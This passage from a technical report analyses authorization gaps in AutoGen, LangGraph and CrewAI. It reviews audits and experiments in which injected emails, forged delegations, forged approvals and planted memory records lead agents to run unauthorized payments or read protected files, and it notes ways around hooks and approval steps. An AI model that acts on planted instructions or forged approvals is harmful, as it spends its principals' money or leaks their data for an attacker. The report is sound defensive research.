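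The connections use gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs. gRPC has built-in TLS and token authentication, and a program supplies credentials when it creates a channel or makes a call, according to gRPC's *Authentication*. AutoGen's documented interface has no parameter for credentials. In Microsoft's *autogen_ext.runtimes.grpc*, the host's constructor takes an address and a list of extra settings. The worker's constructor takes the host's address, the same kind of settings, a tracing tool and a message format. Microsoft's *distributed agent runtime*, a notebook for version 0.7.1, starts the host with only an address.

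The extra settings are unlikely to provide a way to supply credentials. In gRPC's Python library, they are key-value options that configure a channel, and the function that opens an insecure channel also accepts them. The connection is therefore almost certainly unencrypted and unauthenticated by default. AutoGen could in principle set up credentials internally, but it would need a certificate, and developers have no documented way to pass one in.

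At least one user has asked AutoGen's maintainers for instructions on setting up full TLS between all nodes, to make it easier to move work into production. The request, reproduced in Good First Issue's *need docs/bicep/etc for how to setup with full TLS between all nodes* (2024), dates from 26 November 2024 and was still open in May 2026. Krishnamaneni reports that Microsoft has since archived AutoGen, so an official answer is unlikely.

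The risk depends on the host's address. Microsoft's example uses "localhost", which only programs on the same machine can reach, so encryption adds little there. If the shop gave the host a network address, any program that could reach the port could advertise agents, subscribe to topics and send messages under any sender ID. The shop could block programs without a trusted certificate by putting a proxy that requires mutual TLS in front of each machine. But the host would still take the sender's ID from the message, so a compromised mail-reading worker could present itself as the coordinator.

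### LangGraph's shared state

In LangGraph, agents can communicate through a shared state, whose fields the developer declares, instead of sending each other messages. In the 1.x releases, the library passes the current state to a node, and the node returns new values for the fields it changes. If a field has its own merge function, called a reducer, that function combines the new value with the old one. Otherwise, the new value replaces the old one. For conversations, developers usually choose a reducer that adds new messages to the end of the list but replaces an earlier message if a new one has the same ID.

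Suppose the shop's state contains the conversation, an order number and a field for the approved amount. The mail reader's node runs its model on the thread, and the output includes a claim that finance has approved 4,000 euros. If the node copies that sum into the approved-amount field, later nodes receive only a number from the field. The state does not record which node wrote it or what text that node was reading. Any node can also update any field, so the mail reader's node could overwrite an amount that trusted code had set earlier.

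However, a node is a function written by a programmer, and the model inside it can change only the fields that the function returns. The shop could write the mail reader's node to return only a summary, and a separate node without a model could copy the amount owed from the order record. The shop could also declare an input for the payments node that contains only the order number and the amount owed, so the false approval would never reach the payments agent. LangGraph makes this separation easy, but letting all the agents share the conversation is simpler.

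When agents do share it, an agent's replies usually stay in the assistant role. The payments agent's model would then read the mail reader's report as its own earlier reply. To prevent this confusion, LangChain's message objects, which LangGraph uses, have an optional name, which is set by the code that builds the message. According to LangChain's *name*, this helps distinguish which agent produced a message, and some providers, notably OpenAI, accept it.

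Some models never receive the field that holds the sending agent's name. LangGraph Supervisor, an add-on for teams with a coordinating agent, therefore includes LangChain's *add_inline_agent_name* function, which writes the name into the message and puts XML tags around the name and the content. The tags show the model which agent produced the content, but they are ordinary text, so a stranger can type the same tags in an email.

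### Fixed routes and handoff tools

LangGraph usefully lets developers fix the route in ordinary code. An ordinary edge always leads to the same node, regardless of what a model has written, while a conditional edge calls a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. The shop could use a conditional edge to send the payments node any refund up to the amount owed, and send everything else to a person. The stranger's email can't affect this comparison as long as the refund amount and the amount owed both come from the shop's own records.

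*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested such a route. With a deterministic workflow added, LangGraph rejected forged requests before any privileged action ran, but a version without the workflow's check accepted a made-up reviewer's approval. The three other frameworks tested showed the same pattern, though they blocked the forgeries by other means, so the protection came from added code. LangGraph helps because developers must write routing for every program and can include a check there.

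A node can also set the route itself by returning a Command, an object that contains both an update to the state and the name of the node to run next. A Command can lead to a node even if the developer has drawn no edge to it, so someone who reviews only the drawn edges may miss a path to the payments node. Krishnamaneni's audit of the documentation on 16 November 2026 lists conditional edges and Command as LangGraph's two means of adaptive routing.

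A handoff tool lets a model trigger a Command. When the coordinator's model calls a tool such as "transfer to payments", the tool returns a Command that names the payments agent and specifies what goes into its state. The model's output determines when a handoff tool is called, but the developer decides which tools exist and whether the payments agent receives the whole conversation, the last message or a few checked fields.

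LangChain also documents a pattern where subagents are tools, and the coordinator calls the payments agent much like any other function. In the simplest version, the coordinator's model writes a request as a string, and the payments agent starts with only that string in its conversation. The email can't mislead the payments agent directly, but the agent also can't check the request against the email thread.

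### Checkpoints as a channel

LangGraph can save copies of the state, called checkpoints, as it runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the library for complex workflows that need explicit control flow and checkpointing. Once the developer has attached a store for checkpoints, such as a database, LangGraph saves one after each step under a thread ID that the calling program chooses. When the program later starts a run with the same thread ID, LangGraph loads the last checkpoint and continues from there.

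This makes the store a channel between agents, and between an agent and its own later runs. If Monday's run saved the sentence "finance has approved 4,000 euros", the payments agent can read it on Thursday, when the email itself may no longer be in the context. Anyone who can write to the database can also change what the next node reads. LangGraph has a function for editing the saved state between runs, which developers use to correct an agent's mistake or test a different continuation. The caller can choose which node LangGraph attributes the edit to, so the attribution is only as reliable as the code that called the function.

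A thread ID identifies a conversation but does not authorize anyone to open it. If the shop's website took the thread ID from a customer's request without checking whose thread it was, a customer who supplied another customer's ID could continue that person's conversation. The website has to make this check because the library receives only the ID.

Pauses for human approval depend on the same mechanism. LangGraph saves the state and stops the run, and the shop's program later resumes it with the person's answer. LangGraph cannot verify whether the answer came from the finance department or from a web form that anyone can open, so the shop's program has to check this before resuming.

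### Roles and delegation in CrewAI

A CrewAI agent's role, goal and backstory all go into its model's prompt. The role also serves as the agent's name when other agents give it work. According to CrewAI's *Collaboration*, for version 1.15.11, an agent receives two extra tools when a developer sets `allow_delegation` to true, one to delegate work to a coworker and one to ask a coworker a question. The delegation tool takes three strings: the task, its context and the coworker.

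For the refund, the coordinator's model might write:

- task: "Refund 4,000 euros to the account below"
- context: "The customer has complained. Finance has approved the payment"
- coworker: "Payments Specialist"

The model writes all three arguments. The tool has no argument for the sender, the email the context is based on, or a limit on the amount. A program must extract the amount from a sentence before comparing it with the order record.

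In its 2025 releases, CrewAI looked for an agent whose role matched the third string and created a new task for it, with the first string as the description and the second as the context. It ran this task with the same code and prompt template as a task written by the developer. The new task required the agent's best answer to "your coworker", without saying which one. A payments agent would therefore have received the stranger's request as a normal assignment, except that it was marked as coming from a coworker.

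Turning off CrewAI's delegation setting prevents an agent from delegating, because the agent then lacks the tool to do so. CrewAI recommends turning it off for specialists, mainly to stop agents from passing work back and forth forever. But the setting alone does not limit what a coordinator can ask for or which agents it can ask. For finer rules, CrewAI suggests writing guidelines into the agent's backstory, and its example tells an agent to escalate only blocking issues to the project manager. The model will probably follow such guidelines most of the time, but nothing outside the model enforces them.

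The sample function CrewAI suggests for monitoring delegation has a similar weakness. It reports a delegation whenever an agent's output contains the phrase "Delegate work to coworker", so a quoted email containing the phrase would set it off.

### Managers and earlier results

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that CrewAI creates the manager agent automatically in hierarchical mode. Developers can supply their own instead. The manager has the delegation tool and a prompt about coordinating people's work, but no independent way to check what finance has approved. If it accepts an instruction in the mail reader's summary, its position at the top of the hierarchy only makes that instruction look more official.

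Text also moves between tasks without delegation. A developer can list earlier tasks as the context of a later one, and CrewAI then inserts their outputs into the later task's prompt. If the payments task lists the mail-reading task as its context, the payments agent reads the mail reader's output, including the false approval. The developer sets these connections in code and no model can add one, so the developer controls which agents' outputs reach the payments agent, but not their content. Agents with memory turned on can also recall past interactions, so a false statement may return in a later run even if the tasks aren't connected.

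CrewAI's flows offer a stricter alternative. Krishnamaneni's audit of version 1.15.41 lists a router that sends work down one path or another. As in LangGraph, a programmer can write the router as an ordinary comparison between the requested refund and the amount owed.

### What a CrewAI fingerprint proves

CrewAI gives every agent, task and crew a fingerprint when it creates them, using code in its `crewai.security` module. According to CrewAI's *Fingerprinting*, a fingerprint contains a UUID (a long identifier meant to be unique), a creation time and a dictionary of metadata. Developers can edit the metadata but cannot set the UUID or creation time, which are generated automatically. CrewAI lists auditing and "ensuring component identity integrity" among the uses.

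CrewAI's fingerprint cannot reveal whether somebody has tampered with an agent's instructions, because it stays the same when the instructions change. In the documentation's example, a developer gives an agent a new goal and then confirms that the fingerprint is unchanged. This is sensible for tracking an agent over time, but it differs from a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short value computed from some data that changes if the data changes.

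A fingerprint also cannot prove who is presenting it. A developer can generate one from a seed, such as "my-agent-id", and the same seed always gives the same UUID, so anyone who knows or guesses the seed can produce the identifier on another machine. Without a seed, an outsider could not feasibly guess the fingerprint, but it is meant to be logged, and anyone who reads the logs can copy it. A credential would require something the holder can use without revealing it, such as the private key in mutual TLS. A fingerprint can still help an investigator work out which agent did what, as long as nobody has had a reason to lie about it.

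The delegation tool takes three strings, none of which is meant for a fingerprint. When the coordinator requests a payment of 4,000 euros, the payments agent's model receives a task and a context, while the fingerprints stay in the program's records.

### The three frameworks compared

In all three frameworks, the payments agent already has the tool that moves the money when an instruction arrives. A handoff therefore passes on a request but doesn't grant permission to use the tool, and the limits on that request depend on what the developer has built around the tool. The table covers AutoGen's two layers separately because they carry messages in different forms.

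| | AutoGen AgentChat | AutoGen Core | LangGraph | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of communication | Chat message, broadcast to the team | Program object, sent to an agent or published to a topic | Update to the shared state | Task and context as text, or an earlier task's output |
| Form of identity | Source name, a plain string | Agent ID made of a type and a key | Node name, and an optional name on messages | Role, plus a fingerprint for tracking |
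| Who can write | Every team member and the calling program | Code with access to the runtime, and probably any program that can reach a distributed host | Every node, and anyone who can edit the checkpoints | Agents with delegation turned on, and earlier tasks that the developer has connected |
| What crosses a handoff | Mainly the next agent's name, since the conversation is already shared | The message and the stated sender ID | The fields or messages that the developer's code selects | Two strings that the delegating model wrote |
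| Where authority resides | The agents' tools and the developer's handoff lists | The agents' tools and any conditions in their handlers | The nodes' code and tools, and the routes between nodes | The agents' tools, the delegation setting and the manager's judgment |

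## Which checks do these frameworks leave out by default?

Two audits from 2026 examined which checks a framework runs by default between an instruction to the payments agent and the payment. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) traces a single tool call through the source code of LangGraph and two other libraries. In August, Dantuluri and Sundi checked LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen against a list of requirements for delegated authority.

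### Four threats and eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker may control every word an agent's model writes. A system meets their standard only if such an agent still cannot exceed the authority somebody delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- T1, confused deputy: injected text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for the attacker.
- T2, token theft: an attacker copies a bearer credential and uses it from somewhere else.
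- T3, privilege escalation: injected text leads an agent to acquire or use permissions that its task does not need.
- T4, compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over an agent that received more authority than its task required.

The false refund is a case of T1, since the payments agent is entitled to send money. From the threats they derive eight requirements:

- R1, delegation provenance: cryptographic evidence traces the authority at every handoff back to a person who granted it.
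- R2, attenuation: a handoff can narrow authority but never widen it.
- R3, sender-bound credentials: a token works only for the program that received it from the issuer.
- R4, short lifetimes: credentials expire soon after issue, so a thief has little time to use one.
- R5, rotation: keys and secrets change automatically, which limits how long a stolen one stays useful.
- R6, revocation: an administrator can withdraw authority, and the enforcement points learn of it promptly.
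- R7, audit: a log that nobody can alter unnoticed links every privileged action to the chain of delegation behind it.
- R8, enforcement outside the model: infrastructure decides whether an action may go ahead, and the model never does.

They treat R8 as the requirement that the other requirements depend on. If the model's output determines what the agent may do, anyone who controls that output also controls the agent's permissions.

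| Framework | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Threats its defaults stop | Requirements its defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran a compiled graph with a scripted agent | None of four | None of eight |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code that executes tools | None of four | None of eight |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code that executes tools | None of four | None of eight |

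### How strong the result is

Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by building a real graph with a script in place of the model. The script requested tools outside the agent's task, and LangGraph ran them. Using a script was sensible because it shows how the framework handles a bad request without depending on whether a particular model makes one. However, the test doesn't measure how often models make such requests.

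The evidence for CrewAI and AutoGen comes from reading their code, without running it. An inspection of the base classes through which each library executes tools found no authorization checks. This is good evidence about the ordinary execution path, but the inspection could have missed a check elsewhere in the library.

They also report that a "default runtime" they built stopped none of the four attacks. They had given it one broad credential, passed that credential unchanged to every sub-agent, and let the model approve its own actions. This design made failure certain, so the result is not evidence about any named framework.

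Their employer, VotalAI, sells a product called LLM Shield, which they say satisfies all eight requirements. They also wrote the requirements and rated the frameworks themselves, and they have not released their reference implementation. Some of the ratings also look careless. They rated a fourth system, the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools), in two tables and gave it different ratings on three of the eight requirements. Such errors are less likely in the ratings of the three frameworks, because all of them are "absent".

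Several of the missing checks concern credentials, which these libraries are not designed to issue. The shop's developer puts the payment service's password into the tool, and how long the password lasts depends on the payment service. The shop could meet R3, R4 and R5 with SPIFFE certificates under any of the three frameworks, if the payment service accepted them. R1 and R2 are harder to meet with an outside system because they concern the shop's handoffs, which happen inside the framework's own process.

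CrewAI is marked "absent" on R7, but "partial" would have been as defensible. The fingerprints that CrewAI recommends for "a traceable chain of operations" meet part of the requirement, but they do not protect the log from alteration or trace an action back to the person who authorized it.

### From the model's reply to the payment

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, examined whether any code checks the argument values in a model's tool call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails. The audit covers specific versions of the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another library for building agents) and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. It does not cover CrewAI or AutoGen.

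Suppose the coordinator's instruction has convinced the payments agent's model. In LangGraph, the refund then goes through these steps:

1. The model's reply names the refund tool and supplies an order number, the amount 4000 and the stranger's account number.
2. A routing function inspects the last message. As LangChain's *tool node* describes it, a message that contains tool calls goes to the node that runs tools, and any other message ends the run.
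3. The node looks up the tool's name in a dictionary of the tools it holds.
4. If the developer has supplied a wrapper function, the node passes the call to it. The default in LangChain's *ToolNode* is `None`, so normally the node skips this step.
5. The tool's own base code compares the arguments with a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types. The amount is a number and the account is a piece of text, so both pass.
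6. The refund function runs, using the shop's password for the payment service.

LangGraph can stop the call at step 3 if the tool does not exist and at step 5 if an argument has the wrong form. It never compares the amount with the order record or checks whose account it is. Outside the tool itself, the only natural place for such checks is step 4, which is empty unless a developer adds code there.

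Step 5 is also designed to help the model correct its mistakes, not to act as a security check. When a model supplies invalid arguments, the node by default sends it a description of the error so that it can try again. This helps when the model has forgotten an argument, but a shop that had just refused to pay a stranger 4,000 euros would want a person to know about the attempt.

LangChain's older agents work in much the same way. A parser turns the model's text into an action, and a dispatcher looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's input. The library offers callbacks, which are functions it calls when events occur during a run, but Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value cannot reliably block a tool call.

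Mellafe Zuvic also ran the code. The test defined two LangChain tools, one to issue refunds and one to change the account that receives a merchant's payouts, both connected to a mock payment system. In place of a deceived model, the test used a fixed output containing a request to change the payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change. A similar test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

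Dantuluri and Sundi regard the two audits as corroborating each other. That is fair for LangGraph, since two teams using different methods found the same thing missing, but it doesn't apply to CrewAI and AutoGen, which only one of the audits examined.

### Why a well-formed account number passes

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which limits the tools an agent can call, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call with particular values may go ahead. Capability gating has little in common with Hardy's capabilities except the name.

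In the refund example, capability gating is already in place when the email arrives. The shop rightly gave the refund tool only to the payments agent, but the false refund uses that tool. Removing the tool would prevent the theft and would also block every legitimate refund.

A stricter schema would not help much either. It could use the two check digits in European bank account numbers to reject typing errors, but the stranger's account is real, so its number would pass. The amount, 4,000, is also valid. The call is wrong because, according to the order record, the shop owes this customer 40 euros, payable to a particular card.

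A developer can put rules about values into a schema. An example in LangChain's *Agents*, a reference page from 2025, rejects every number except 37. A shop could similarly cap refunds at 500 euros, which would stop the 4,000 euro payment but still let a stranger take 499. To prevent that too, the code has to look up what the shop owes on this order, which is a per-call authorization check that the developer has written and placed in the schema.

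### LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit

LlamaIndex 0.14.23 builds the same kind of dictionary, checks that the requested tool is in it, and calls the tool with the model's arguments. If the name is unknown, LlamaIndex returns a message to the model that the tool was not found. Mellafe Zuvic points out that the library does not treat this as a security event, although a request for a tool the agent was never given may indicate an attack. A person can approve a call only if the tool's author has built in an approval step.

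The Stripe Agent Toolkit lets agents use the services of Stripe, a payment company. It has two controls: a fixed list of permitted actions and a restricted key, which limits what Stripe will accept from its holder. Both are useful, and the key has the advantage that Stripe enforces it on its own servers. But neither control distinguishes one refund from another. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's values for the amount, currency, customer, price, quantity, original payment and the web address where the customer is sent afterwards.

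The services behind a toolkit may still reject a request. Stripe's ordinary refunds go back to the original means of payment and cannot exceed the original charge, so the false refund of 4,000 euros would fail even if the toolkit forwarded it. A refund that met both conditions would succeed even if the customer wasn't owed one. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server for agents and reports no specific vulnerability in any of the products, only a decision that their designs leave to the developer.

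### Human approval in LangChain

The audits describe defaults, which developers can change in several documented ways. The most direct one in LangChain is a component that pauses a tool call until a person decides on it. According to LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it, which stops it from running. The developer can also allow the reviewer to reply in place of the tool's result.

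The component is off until a developer adds it to an agent and lists the tools it should cover. It also needs a checkpoint store. Any tool not on the list runs without a pause.

Since version 1.3.3 of the langchain package, the developer can also supply a function that checks a call's arguments to determine whether the call needs a reviewer. The shop could use this to pause any refund above the amount owed and let the rest through. This is close to per-call authorization, except that a call that fails the check goes to a person instead of being refused.

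LangChain runs the function a second time when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs review by then, LangChain runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop pauses refunds only outside office hours, and the 4,000 euro refund pauses at ten in the evening. When someone in finance rejects it at nine the next morning, the function runs again, this time during office hours, and the refund goes out. LangChain's documentation describes this problem and requires the function to give the same result for the same call every time.

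A newer mode, available from version 1.4.6, gives each call its own pause, and LangChain recommends it for new agents. But if a program submits several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their pauses still appear to be open. Anyone who then answers again runs those tools a second time, and the customer may get two refunds.

### Guardrails before and after the run

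LangChain calls checks on an agent's inputs and outputs "guardrails", and lists blocking prompt injection among their uses. All the guardrails described in LangChain's *Guardrails* are components that a developer adds to an agent. The two ready-made ones are human approval and a detector that finds personal data, such as email addresses and credit card numbers, and can mask it or stop the run.

Once added, this filter checks the user's messages but, by default, not tool results. In the shop, the mail reader fetches the stranger's email with a tool, so the filter doesn't check it. The filter is also a poor match for this email because it looks for personal data, and the harm comes from a false statement.

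What a custom guardrail can prevent depends on when it runs. One example in the documentation searches the first user message for banned words before the agent starts. Another uses a second model to judge whether the final reply is safe after the agent has finished. The agent makes the payment between these two checks, so the money has already gone when the second model reads "I have refunded the customer". To stop the payment, the shop needs a check around the tool call.

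In LangGraph, a developer can put a check in the wrapper at step 4. The wrapper receives the requested call, the tool, the current state and a function that executes the tool. If the wrapper does not call that function, the tool does not run. LangChain mentions retries as a reason to call the function more than once, but a developer can also use the wrapper to refuse a call. Mellafe Zuvic is right that callbacks are for observation, but the audit does not discuss this wrapper.

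A developer can also remove the dangerous argument from the model's control. LangGraph lets a tool take some of its arguments from the shared state. According to the LangChain reference, the model never sees these arguments, because the library leaves them out of the schema and fills them in after the model writes its call. The refund tool could ask the model only for a reason and take the order number, amount and card from the state, so the model could not choose the stranger's account as the refund's destination. The shop must still make sure that trusted code put those values into the state.

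### CrewAI's hooks and what happens when they fail

CrewAI's equivalent of the wrapper is a hook, a function that CrewAI runs before every tool call. CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks*, for version 1.15.3, shows that the hook receives the tool's name and arguments, along with the agent, task and crew. The hook can change the arguments, or block the call by raising an error named `HookAborted`. CrewAI then reports to the agent that a hook blocked the tool, and the run continues.

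This release is older than the one Dantuluri and Sundi audited, so CrewAI already had a way to enforce a decision outside the model when they marked R8 as absent. The mark is still correct for the defaults, because no hook runs until a developer registers one.

The shop could write a hook that looks up the order and raises `HookAborted` if the requested refund exceeds the amount owed. But if the hook raises any other error, CrewAI discards the error and runs the tool. CrewAI's *Execution hooks* calls this "fail-open" and explains that one buggy hook should not crash a whole run. It warns developers not to rely on ordinary errors to stop a call.

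That is reasonable for logging, but for a payment it is the opposite of the fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If the order database is down for a minute, the hook cannot look up the order, the framework ignores the error and the shop refunds the 4,000 euros. An attacker might even cause the failure. If the refund tool accepts the amount as text, the comma in "4,000" makes Python's usual conversion to a number fail. The shop can avoid this by catching every error inside the hook and raising `HookAborted` instead, but a developer has to know to do so.

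Hooks can also be skipped because their filters don't match. A developer can restrict a hook to certain tools or to agents with a certain role, but CrewAI also puts the role text into the agent's prompt. If someone renames "Payments Specialist" to "Refunds Specialist" to improve the prompt, a hook restricted to the old role no longer runs.

CrewAI also offers an example hook that acts as an approval gate. It shows the tool's name and arguments and continues only if somebody types "yes". It reads the answer from the terminal, so it suits a developer running the agent locally better than a refund system on a server.

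### Paths around a check

AutoGen's core layer has a comparable place to attach checks, an intervention handler that can drop a message before delivery. The handler can intercept a tool call only if the request to run the tool is sent as a message, so calls that an assistant runs itself bypass it.

LangGraph's controls are similarly limited. The wrapper applies to one tool node and the approval component to one agent, so a second agent with its own copy of the refund tool needs its own protection. A node written as ordinary code can bypass both controls by calling the payment service directly.

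A LangGraph tool node runs any tool in its dictionary without checking whether the developer showed that tool to the model that wrote the call. If the shop's agents shared one tool node, a deceived mail reader could run the refund tool by writing its name in a call. Giving each agent its own tool node prevents this, but the mail reader could still trigger a refund by getting the coordinator to request one from the payments agent.

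| Control | Can it refuse an action? | On by default? | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list for each agent (all three frameworks) | Yes, by the tool's name | Yes, with the tools the developer chose | Argument values, and requests made through another agent |
| Argument schema | Yes, if an argument has the wrong form | Yes | Harmful values in the right form |
| LangChain human approval | Yes | No | Tools not on its list, and calls that the developer's function exempts |
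| LangChain personal-data filter | It can stop the run | No | Tool results, unless the developer includes them |
| LangGraph tool wrapper | Yes, by not running the tool | No | Tools that run outside its node |
| CrewAI tool hook | Yes, with `HookAborted` | No | Calls during which the hook itself fails |
| AutoGen intervention handler | Yes, by dropping a message | No | Tools that an agent runs without sending a message |

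### Releases since the audits

LangGraph has moved from 1.2.10 to 1.2.24 since Dantuluri and Sundi tested it. LangChain's *Changelog* lists no default check on argument values in any of the main releases of 2026. The closest addition, in September's langchain 1.4.0, passes on a label that a tool's provider can attach to destructive tools. A developer can use the label to decide which tools need approval, but has to trust the provider to have set it.

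AutoGen's result is unlikely to change because the framework no longer gets new features. Microsoft's Agent Framework has an optional component, FIDES, that labels all content as trusted or untrusted.

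## What do attackers achieve in experiments?

A missing check does harm only when a model requests something it shouldn't. In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta, Aryal and Bertino tried twelve ways of causing such requests in LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11, an open-source agent system with its own runtime. Two of these attacks, the forged reviewer's approval that LangGraph's added workflow blocked and a forged request from another agent, succeeded in all four frameworks without a check and failed in all four with one.

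### Twelve attacks on four frameworks

Each experiment combined a harmless task, such as summarizing a project report, with an attacker who had a different goal. The attacker could write instructions, plant text or files for the agents to read, tamper with what went into their memory, and pose as another agent, but had no stolen credentials or administrator access. All four frameworks used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini so that differences between models would not distort the comparison. For the attacks on files and commands, Lazer and colleagues counted a success only if the unauthorized action took place, not if the model wrote a harmful command that never ran.

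| What the attacker tried | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Asking for a secret file in the user's request | Three wordings failed everywhere; a fourth made the model call the file-reading tool in every framework except AutoGen |
| Asking for the same file in a document the agent reads | The same |
| Combining permitted tools to read and copy a secret | All four read the secret |
| Adding harmful system commands to a task | Failed in all four |
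| Passing an encoded instruction to a privileged agent | Succeeded in three; LangChain created the file under a wrong name |
| Redirecting a file link after the permission check | Succeeded in all four |
| Listing a file outside the permitted folder | Failed in all four |
| Getting a planning agent to request remote control of the machine | Blocked in all four at the last step |
| Planting false claims in the conversation | Agents repeated them in 66.9 to 92.8 percent of answers |
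| Planting false records in long-term memory | Agents repeated them in 45.1 to 49.3 percent of answers |
| Forging a delegation from one agent to another | Succeeded in all four without a check, failed in all four with one |
| Forging a reviewer's approval | Succeeded in all four without a check, failed in all four with one |

### Forged requests and forged approvals

The forged delegation worked much like the false refund. The attacker hid a request in a project summary, asking for a protected file and claiming an administrator's authority. One agent read the summary and turned the request into a structured handoff, with fields for the action, the file and the justification. A second agent, which had permission to read files, opened the file and copied its contents into the final report. The structured format didn't prevent the attack, because the first agent had filled in the fields from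 the attacker's text.

The protected version checked whether the request came from an agent with the right to delegate. If it didn't, the check deleted the action and the file name from the handoff. The second agent also lost its file-reading tool or was replaced by an agent without it. Because the second agent never received the request and couldn't have carried it out, the experiment doesn't show a model learning to refuse.

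In the forged approval attack, the attacker sent a message openly marked as untrusted. It contained an invented reviewer's decision, with a request number and an authorization level, and the privileged agent acted on it. In the protected version, a separate reviewer recorded the approved action and output file, and a coordinator checked each request against that record. Legitimate requests still went through.

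Both attacks succeeded partly because of how the experiments were designed. The unprotected agent in the approval test was designed to rely on written claims, so the result mainly confirms that no framework added a check of its own and that gpt-4o-mini did not make up for the missing check. The experimenters caution that the outcomes describe their own configurations, not the frameworks themselves. They give one verdict per framework instead of a success rate, and report no attempts to get around the checks once they were in place.

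### Instructions and permissions that travel

The shop keeps the payment tool away from the agent that reads strangers' emails. Lazer and colleagues tested this kind of separation with a decoding agent that had no access to files and a second agent that could create them. The decoder translated an attacker's encoded instruction, the program automatically passed the result to the second agent, and that agent created the file. Denying the decoder file access achieved little because its output still reached an agent that had it.

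In a similar experiment, one agent planned and another could run system commands. When a maintenance request asked for an interactive connection to an outside machine, the planner wrote a command that would have given the attacker remote control. The command reached the second agent, but a detector for such commands then blocked it. A vaguer request produced an ordinary remote-login command, which the simulated system ran.

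The file-link attack exploited the gap between checking a path and opening the file. A check confirmed that a link pointed to a harmless file in the permitted folder. The attacker then redirected the link to a private file, which the agent read. In AutoGen, one agent validated the path and gave its record to another agent, which relied on it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned against reusing the result of an earlier check. A better model would not have helped much, since the flaw was in ordinary code.

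### False claims in the conversation

An attacker who gets the coordinator to accept a false claim that finance has approved 4,000 euros has not yet broken any access rule. To measure how easily this happens, Lazer and colleagues inserted false claims into conversations on twelve operational subjects, presenting them as recaps, handoff notes, emergency notices or reports on past incidents.

| Framework | Answers repeating the false claim | Correct answers without false claims |
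|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| LangGraph | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| LangChain | 78.0% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw | 66.9% | 61.3% |

No framework produced the false claims when nobody had inserted them. OpenClaw's lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because its agents also gave far fewer correct answers in clean conversations. AutoGen's agents still repeated the inserted claims more than 91 percent of the time over three successive questions.

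Adding a review step did not reliably help. In AutoGen a critic reviewed each answer, and in LangGraph a further step verified the draft, but both versions repeated the false claims more often than the LangChain version, which answered directly. The likely reason is that the reviewer had read the same false conversation, the same problem that underlies Krishnamaneni's calculation about unanimous votes. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would have required giving the reviewer a source without the false claims.

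False records in long-term memory had a weaker effect. The search system retrieved them for 82.3 percent of queries, but fewer than half of the answers repeated them. These figures are weak evidence about a well-functioning memory, since the agents answered only 24 to 33 percent of clean questions correctly.

### Crude attacks that failed

Even this small model ignored the best-known kinds of prompt injection: text telling it to disregard its instructions, text imitating the start of a new task, and text claiming a developer's authority. The injection that worked in three frameworks described the secret file as necessary for a complete summary. The models called the tool that reads the file, but none put the secret in the final answer.

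When the attacker added harmful system commands to a task, the model ignored them in LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In LangChain, the model adopted them, but an approval step the experimenters had configured stopped the run before anything happened. Attempts to reach a file outside the permitted folder failed either because ordinary code checked the full path or because a sandbox (an isolated environment) blocked the agent's access to other folders.

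The false refund is more like the wording that worked. The email doesn't tell the agent to disobey anyone, and the shop wants the payments agent to pay approved refunds.

### Cheap models and flagship models

Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models against injections that present a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The twelve low-cost models attempted the action at an average rate of 60.3%, and the fifteen flagship models at 18.9%. gpt-4o-mini, the model Lazer and colleagues used, attempted it every time, making it one of the most easily deceived models in the test. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it.

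The wording of the injection made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted the forbidden action in about 3 percent of trials with a crude injection, but in 46 percent when the same action appeared to serve the task. For GLM-4.7, the rate rose from 28 to 100 percent. In a separate payment test, a message resembling a routine finance department update led gpt-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air to each attempt an unauthorized payout in all ten trials.

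These are rates of attempted theft, because the test environment blocked every real payment. Some flagships were easily deceived, which the averages obscure, and the averages come without confidence intervals. One researcher wrote all the scenarios for the comparison of wordings, and each scenario gave the attacker a single turn. The sweep's full data are in a separate manuscript. Still, the gap is too wide to use the gpt-4o-mini results as an estimate for a system built on a flagship model.

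A team with one flagship model also can't assume that the lower figure applies to its system, because developers often give routine reading to a cheaper model and use the expensive one for coordination.

### A strong coordinator with a weak reader

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested that arrangement in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The coordinators, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, could delegate reading to cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra respectively. The agents used a collection of files to answer questions about 180 fictional facts. The files always included the genuine record, but the experimenters added forgeries that contradicted it. A careful reader could spot most of the forgeries because they were older than the record they claimed to correct and lacked the catalogue line found in every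 genuine record.

| Forgery | Product | Wrong answers, coordinator reading alone | Wrong answers, cheaper model reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note by a supposed senior archivist | Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 |
| Note by a supposed senior archivist | Codex | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
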